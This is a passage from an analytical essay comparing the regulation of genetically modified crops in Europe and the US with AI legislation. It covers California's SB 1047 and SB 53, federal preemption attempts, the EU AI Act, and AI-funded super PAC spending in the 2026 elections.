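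Both sides tried to influence how the study was received. Séralini's team gave journalists early copies only if they promised not to consult other scientists before publication, and he published a book about the study the same month. Kenya banned GM imports that November, partly in response to the study, and kept the ban for ten years. Documents from American lawsuits later showed that Monsanto employees had encouraged scientists to write to the journal, and that its editor had had a consulting contract with the company. The contract was a conflict of interest, but the study still had too few control rats, with only ten.

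Approved GM crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones. The US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies in 2016 and found no good evidence of a difference in risk to human health. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had damaged the environment, though heavy herbicide use on herbicide-tolerant crops had led to resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers. This assessment covers the crops that regulators have examined. Someone could still engineer a harmful plant, or breed one conventionally.

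### Other objections in the language of safety

Many people who opposed GM crops had political rather than scientific concerns. In 2001 Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues reported on focus groups in five European countries, where participants asked who needed these crops, who would profit and who had decided. Few had strong opinions on genetics, and many distrusted institutions that claimed to have everything under control.

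An official who may consider only safety cannot act on such questions. In 2000 a US federal court considered a challenge to the FDA's policy of not requiring labels on GM food. Some plaintiffs had religious reasons for wanting to know what they ate. The court upheld the policy because, under the statute, consumers' wish to know could not justify a compulsory label unless the food was materially different.

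The sociologist Abby Kinchy, in *Seeds, Science, and Struggle* (2012), studied how campaigners in Mexico and Canada adapted to this. She uses the term "scientization" for turning a political conflict into one for technical experts. After researchers reported in 2001 that genes from GM maize had reached traditional varieties in Oaxaca, the dispute was largely about whether their laboratory method was sound and whether the genes endangered biodiversity. Indigenous farmers had wider concerns, because maize was central to their culture and livelihoods and imports under the North American trade agreement had already undercut them. Organic farmers in Saskatchewan said GM canola had spread so widely that they could no longer sell canola as organic. Canadian regulators had asked whether the plant was safe and did not count lost markets as a harm.

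Framing an objection as a safety concern gets officials to consider it, but also gives campaigners a reason to exaggerate weak evidence of danger. Once scientists answer the safety claim, officials may consider the whole complaint refuted, even though nobody has discussed ownership or markets. Companies also benefit from this focus on safety, since a regulator who hears only about toxicity cannot ask whether one firm should control so much of the seed supply. Years earlier, Jasanoff had described this kind of boundary-work, in which regulators decide which questions count as science.

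Many people sincerely feared GM food, especially after mad cow disease, and Pusztai and Séralini believed their results, so not every health claim was a disguise for some other objection. Europe later changed its rules, and what objectors did then can help show whether the old rules had produced some of the safety claims.

### The European standstill and the trade ruling

The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004. EU law still allowed approvals, but in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Several countries also banned products that the EU had already approved. The 1990 directive allowed such bans only if a government had reason to think a product endangered health or the environment, so governments submitted evidence of danger. The EU's scientific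 committees reviewed the evidence and did not find that it justified the bans.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU in 2003. The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health lets countries set their own level of protection but requires them to base restrictions on a scientific assessment of risk. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals and that the national bans did not rest on adequate risk assessments. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. It also did not rule on whether the EU could require approval for every GMO, so the EU's law stayed in place.

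A 2015 change in EU law was a useful test of Kinchy's argument. It let member states keep GM crops off their land for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, or for no stated reason if the company applying for approval agreed. More than half of the member states opted out within months, and the companies did not object. Governments that had spent years submitting evidence that the crops were dangerous no longer needed it. The result fits Kinchy's argument, although a government might have believed its evidence and still preferred the easier route.

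### Gene editing and the EU regulation of 2026

New techniques then blurred the line between modified and conventional plants. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species, and sometimes no laboratory test can distinguish the result from a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with newer mutation techniques fell under the 2001 directive. Plants bred by causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because those methods had a long safety record. The European Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the law did not suit the new plants, and in 2023 it proposed separate rules for them.

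Parliament and the Council of member states adopted that regime on 17 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose makers have edited existing DNA or inserted DNA from species that breeders could already cross with the plant. It divides them into two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
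|---|---|---|
| **Plants** | Those that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding | All others made with these techniques |
| **Before release** | Officials verify that the changes stay within limits on type, size and number | Risk assessment and authorisation, with some flexibility |
| **Labels** | On seed and other planting material only | On food as well |
| **Organic farming** | Prohibited for now | Prohibited |
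| **National bans on growing** | No longer available under GMO law | Still available |

Plants with genes from species that cannot cross with them stay under the old rules. So do edited animals and microorganisms, for which the EU still has no separate pathway (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

The regulation only partly makes the shift described in Europe Sun's press summary, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, from judging plants by how people made them to judging them by their final genetics. Category 1 resembles substantial equivalence, but it compares DNA changes instead of nutrients and toxins. It has the same problem, because a small change can sometimes matter more than a large one. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring a separate safety assessment for food whose composition has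 changed significantly. The breeding method also still affects how a plant is regulated. Organic farmers may not use a category 1 plant, although they may grow a conventional one with the same DNA. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, even though the regulation notes that such plants can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

The text also addresses objections unrelated to safety. An applicant must disclose any patents it knows of, a public database will list every category 1 plant, and seed labels will let growers avoid them. Despite these concessions, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the regulation in April, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to minutes from the Council of the EU (2026).

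According to the European Commission, the regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the older GMO rules until then. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants. Two lawsuits could also affect the regulation. Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review it, and a German association of organic plant breeders, together with others, has brought a separate case before the EU's General Court. Neither court has ruled yet.

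Supporters of Slovakia's case combine several kinds of objection. The consumer group SAFE (2026) worries about labels, traceability and organic certification, but the legal argument it endorses is definitional: the 2018 ruling makes all these plants GMOs. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) says the regulation violates both the precautionary principle and freedom of choice. The science is also disputed. The Slovak Academy of Sciences backed the regulation, and a network of critical scientists replied in ENSSER's *Slovak Academy of Science ignores science to support NGT Regulation* that no scientific argument supports it. That claim goes too far, because the difficulty of telling some edited plants from natural mutants is a scientific argument for the regulation.

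### Two expectations about regulation

First, where officials accept only one kind of evidence, we should expect people to recast their other objections to fit. European governments submitted evidence of danger while the law required it, and once the law changed, many opted out without submitting any. The accepted argument isn't always about safety. In a lawsuit over whether a regulation is valid, a complaint about labels becomes an argument about the definition of a GMO. In AI law, as with crops, the arguments people make to a regulator are therefore an unreliable guide to what they want, and a weak safety argument may accompany a reasonable complaint about something else.

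Second, early framings lead to lasting differences between jurisdictions. Once a law defines its subject, agencies hire staff to apply the definition, courts interpret it and companies plan around it. More than 90 per cent of the maize, soya and cotton that American farmers plant is now GM. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain and Portugal. An American company that wanted compulsory safety approval for every GM crop would have to ask Congress to burden most of its customers. A European politician who wanted to abolish approval would face opposition from organic farmers, many retailers and several national governments.

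Hardened rules can still change. Congress passed a national labelling law for GM food in 2016, which also overrode Vermont's stricter one, and the EU has now exempted many edited plants from its GMO rules. Both reforms left the older system in place. The American law covers labelling and did not create a new safety approval, while the European exemption applies only to plants that pass a test the EU does not require of conventional breeders. Vogel's history gives another reason for caution, because European and American attitudes to risk changed places within a few years when the public became alarmed. Rules are therefore more likely to last where agencies and industries have already been built around them than in a field where legislators are still choosing their first definitions.

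## Effects on AI laws and elections

Legislators in the United States and Europe wrote their first laws on advanced AI while the safety and ethics camps were still arguing about which harms such laws should cover. If that dispute weakens regulation, bills should do worse when the camps split than when they work together. There are too few bills for a statistical test, and they differ in timing, money and requirements, but some are similar enough to compare.

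### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Its co-sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode, and a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women eventually did too. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

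OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents argued that developers cannot foresee everything other people will do with a model, that the threat of liability would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and that Congress should set the rules. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had Andreessen Horowitz as an investor, said the bill would also harm university research. Supporters answered that no university could afford to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, and that the bill's shutdown requirement would apply only to copies that developers still controlled.

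Some opponents used the distraction argument. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. People in the ethics camp had made much the same complaint about the safety camp for years, but usually to ask for more regulation, not to oppose it as Lofgren did. The ethics camp had no common position on the bill with which to answer her.

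Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for AI models from the bill, along with much of the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

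That last objection resembles the ethics camp's view that risk depends on use, so the division between the camps gave Newsom a respectable reason for his veto, though it probably wasn't the deciding one. The bill's opponents included some of the state's most valuable companies and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He was willing to regulate AI in ways that exposed the leading developers to less liability, and in the previous month he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks.

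Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duty** | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
| **Dangerous models** | Withhold them if the risk is unreasonable, and be able to shut them down | No such duty |
| **Outside audits** | Every year | None |
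| **Reporting serious incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| **Maximum penalty** | A share of the cost of the computing power used in training, if the violation causes harm | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 became law while the camps were still divided, partly because it required much less than SB 1047. Newsom had commissioned a report from an expert group co-led by Li, and in June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations, which made it hard for people who had cited Li against SB 1047 to object. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

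The compromise lets developers write and amend their own safety standards. For this reason, Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a magazine essay critical of the industry, calls the law "very relaxed." The law also gives developers a reason to set weaker standards, because it holds them to the ones they set. In early 2026 PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI, saying the company had released a programming model whose safeguards fell short of its own published standards. OpenAI said it had complied with the law.

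Other states nevertheless took up the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover the most powerful models. The laws all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that companies could not follow 50 different rulebooks and that slowing them down would help China. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states.

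The moratorium's opponents agreed on little else. The safety camp wanted states to be able to regulate powerful models while Congress did nothing. Ethics and civil rights groups wanted to keep laws on discrimination and privacy, and child-protection groups wanted limits on chatbots. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a shorter moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, but then withdrew her support. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

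The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Since Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, the result depended on Republican senators, who had more reason to listen to governors and parents than to AI safety researchers or scholars of algorithmic bias. Those two camps enlarged the coalition against the moratorium, but there is no good evidence that the coalition needed them to win.

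The coalition also had an easier task than the supporters of SB 1047, because its members only had to agree that Congress should not restrict states' power to regulate AI. The bill's supporters had to defend a specific threshold, duty and penalty, and each of these gave some of them a reason to withdraw their support.

### Preemption since the vote

Within months, lawmakers tried to revive preemption, a federal override of state laws. In *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), the Future of Life Institute warned subscribers of a new attempt in November, but Congress left preemption out of that year's defence bill.

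President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump also told his advisers to prepare a federal bill that would override many of them. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, one of the ethics camp's main subjects. But it said that the federal bill should leave alone state laws on child safety, the subject that had most worried Republicans about the moratorium. According to Dispatches, by March 2026 Trump had added some measures on child safety and electricity prices but still wanted to override state laws.

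On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large AI developers to disclose and reduce catastrophic risks. In return, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

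This draft is the best test so far of whether legislators can use the camps' differences to divide them. It would give the safety camp national rules on catastrophic risk but reduce other groups' influence in the states. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. At least one safety group rejected it too, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted its complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The offer was apparently too small to break up the coalition of 2025, though a larger one might.

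In July, Obernolte and Trahan joined the Florida Republican Scott Franklin in backing the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to accept independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, and would place lighter duties on smaller developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

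Jacob Coxon's resignation that September increased the pressure on Congress but did not produce a law. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way to do it. In late September, Congress's only plausible step before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

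By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto any bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. A federal law will therefore probably have to include some of what each party wants, so another trade between national rules and state powers is likely.

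### Two kinds of provision in the EU's AI Act

The European Union put the concerns of both camps into one law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly covered how people use AI. The final 2024 text bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score people's credit, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

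After the release of ChatGPT, EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, with extra duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report incidents.

Both camps had asked for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute feared what the models might become, while a 2023 brief from the AI Now Institute, signed by Timnit Gebru among others, warned that an exemption would let large developers push responsibility for harm onto their customers. The camps could support the same change without resolving their dispute. Legislators did not have to choose between them because the Act deals with rights and systemic risks in separate articles.

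The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk uses, largely because the technical standards were late. The code of practice for the most powerful models requires developers always to assess four risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), but discrimination is not one of them. Officials may therefore give the two camps' concerns unequal attention when they carry out a law that includes both.

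### Super PACs and the Bores primary

In the United States, the dispute over AI law moved into the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing.

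*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit in the Public First network on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Dario Amodei separately gave the network $1 million. Because of the condition, Anthropic's donation should not count as campaign spending, though it may have freed other money for campaigns.

Both networks' money was hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that Public First had not disclosed who was funding its super PACs.

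The networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most powerful AI models. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that he and Wiener announced campaigns for Congress in the same week. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, about 42 per cent of everything they spent in the primaries.

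Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's opponents spent nearly twice as much as it did, so the result does not show that its money worked. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation either.

The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Both men have reasons to say so, and Public First's $15 million could also explain his rise. But industry groups became more cautious. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races by late June. By late October, however, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to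 contested general-election races.

### What happened in November

Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them, according to Gage. The largest was for South Carolina's Senate seat, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future won mostly in safe seats.

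The Democrats that Public First backed won, including Wiener, who will take the San Francisco seat that Pelosi is leaving. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. The two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was the only one both groups opposed. Tomorrow Together's leaders include a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

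The ethics camp had no super PAC, so voters heard its complaint about corporate power mainly from these populists, who share it. Much of the money on both sides came from people who had made fortunes in AI or worked for its leading companies. Campaign finance reformers object to such donations regardless of which side wins. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen together and argues that their donations drown out the public.

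### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they count different things. The highest total, from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), combines the super PACs of the AI and cryptocurrency industries. White's later article *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes about $170 million of that to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

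| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs, in primaries and the general election | White |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate seats | Stan, using White's tracker |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by AI super PACs, recorded by 6 November | Gage, using Transformer's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only | Sledge |
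| More than $180 million | Money given by AI companies and their leading figures to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

The two totals for AI super PACs, $79 million and $72.3 million, probably differ because the trackers include different committees and dates. Totals also differ for single races. For Graham's race, Gage reports $3.2 million from official records and $4.8 million from press reports, while White reports nearly $4.1 million. The gap between the $180 million given and the less than $80 million spent is larger but easier to explain. Groups saved some of the money, used some for salaries and general advertising, and could not legally spend some of it on elections.

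Reports of Leading the Future's income vary too. Its founders announced about $100 million in August 2025, and AI Directory's *AI worries rising not top midterm issue yet* cites a figure of $140 million from the following spring. These figures may include money promised as well as money received. The network had just over $20 million left after the election.

Despite these differences, accelerationist super PACs spent less than those of the safety camp and the populists. Of the $72.3 million in Gage's total, the accelerationist groups spent $27.9 million and the others spent $44.4 million. The industry therefore did not outspend its critics in these races, contrary to popular belief, although it may do so in lobbying, and some of the critics' money also came from the industry.

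### Why the effect of the money is hard to isolate

Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans and that NBC projected them to win at least 258 of the 435 House seats. In the races Gage describes, a candidate's party usually predicted the result better than the source of the advertising did. The clearest evidence comes from Public First, which promoted the same cause through both parties and got opposite results. In one Florida district, it backed a Republican, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

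The same caution applies to the populists' perfect record, because nine of their ten targets were Republicans, who may have lost because of a Democratic wave. Such a wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but that is only one race, and voters may have had local reasons to replace him.

Anger over data centres also affected elections. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report of an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races running advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. A candidate backed by AI investors might have lost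 votes over this issue even if no super PAC had campaigned against them.

The Democratic wave and voters' anger over data centres may not be separate causes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the anger with helping the Democrats win. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, conclude that AI's influence on the congressional results is unclear. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

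Super PACs also choose which races to enter. Groups that back safe candidates will win most of their races even if their advertising does nothing, and groups that enter only close races will win fewer of them if opinion turns against one party. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need to compare the change in votes across similar districts with and without the spending. Primaries offer better evidence because party plays no role in them, but both sides spent heavily in the largest one.

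Money can affect laws without deciding elections if legislators fear it. Leading the Future's attack on Bores could have discouraged other state legislators from writing AI bills, but the group's defeats in November weaken that threat. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though Leading the Future says it will return in 2028.

### The two expectations from the crop dispute

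The history of genetically modified crops suggests that people recast their objections to fit the arguments officials accept. American politics gives people several reasons to do the same with AI. Because Trump's order would spare child-safety laws, a state legislator with any worry about chatbots has a reason to write a child-safety bill. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would reward anyone who could describe a rule as governing a model's use instead of its development. People who fear for their jobs could not vote on automation in November, though many could vote on a data centre.

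The evidence that people recast their objections is thin. European governments stopped supplying evidence that GM crops were dangerous once the law let them opt out without it. American campaigners have faced no similar test, and many people who oppose a data centre simply do not want to pay more for electricity. The comparison also has an important flaw, because European regulators decided whether anyone could grow a crop and considered mainly evidence about safety. No single office controls AI in the United States, and legislators will listen to arguments about fraud, jobs, children, national security or extinction.

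The other expectation is that early framings lead to lasting differences between jurisdictions, and some of these are already visible. The EU kept the risk categories of its 2021 proposal and added general-purpose models. New York and Illinois adopted the same kind of rules as California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act would extend several of them to the whole country. A law based on SB 53 will not help people who believe they lost a job or a loan because of a biased program.

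It is too early to say whether these differences will last, since most of the laws are less than three years old and Congress could still override the American ones. There is also reason to expect less divergence than with GM crops. A government can keep those out of its country's fields, but an AI company usually sells much the same model everywhere, so the strictest large market may influence what it does elsewhere. On catastrophic risk, the EU and California already ask for similar things, including a written safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The EU and the United States differ more on discrimination, where the EU has written rules for AI and Congress has not.

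### Whether the division weakens regulation

The argument that infighting weakens regulation relies heavily on California's SB 1047, when a congresswoman and Governor Newsom could use one camp's complaint against the other's bill. Opponents could say they cared about more important harms, without having to defend the technology. A joint reply from the two camps would have made this less convincing, although Newsom accepted a weaker bill a year later without such a reply.

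There is also a good argument for keeping the camps separate. The safety camp can bring Nobel laureates and company insiders to a hearing, while the ethics camp and its allies can bring people AI has already harmed. Child-protection groups persuade Republicans who would ignore both camps. A single movement would have to choose one message and probably lose some of these people. The coalition that defeated the 2025 moratorium did not share a view of what was wrong with AI, and the EU passed a law that contains both camps' demands.

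Groups can also use a camp's arguments without joining it. On 12 November 2026, online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models, warning of "catastrophic" risks, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A few years earlier, such groups would more likely have sued over privacy or harm to children.

Each argument fits some of the cases. Separate camps seem to do little harm, and may help, when the aim is to block a bill, because each can oppose it for its own reasons. Division does more harm when supporters have to agree on one text and opponents can offer one camp what it wants while taking something from another. The June 2026 draft contained such an offer and failed. A stronger offer of binding limits on the most powerful models, in return for ending state laws on algorithmic discrimination,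 would be harder for the safety camp to refuse, but the ethics camp would have little reason to accept it.
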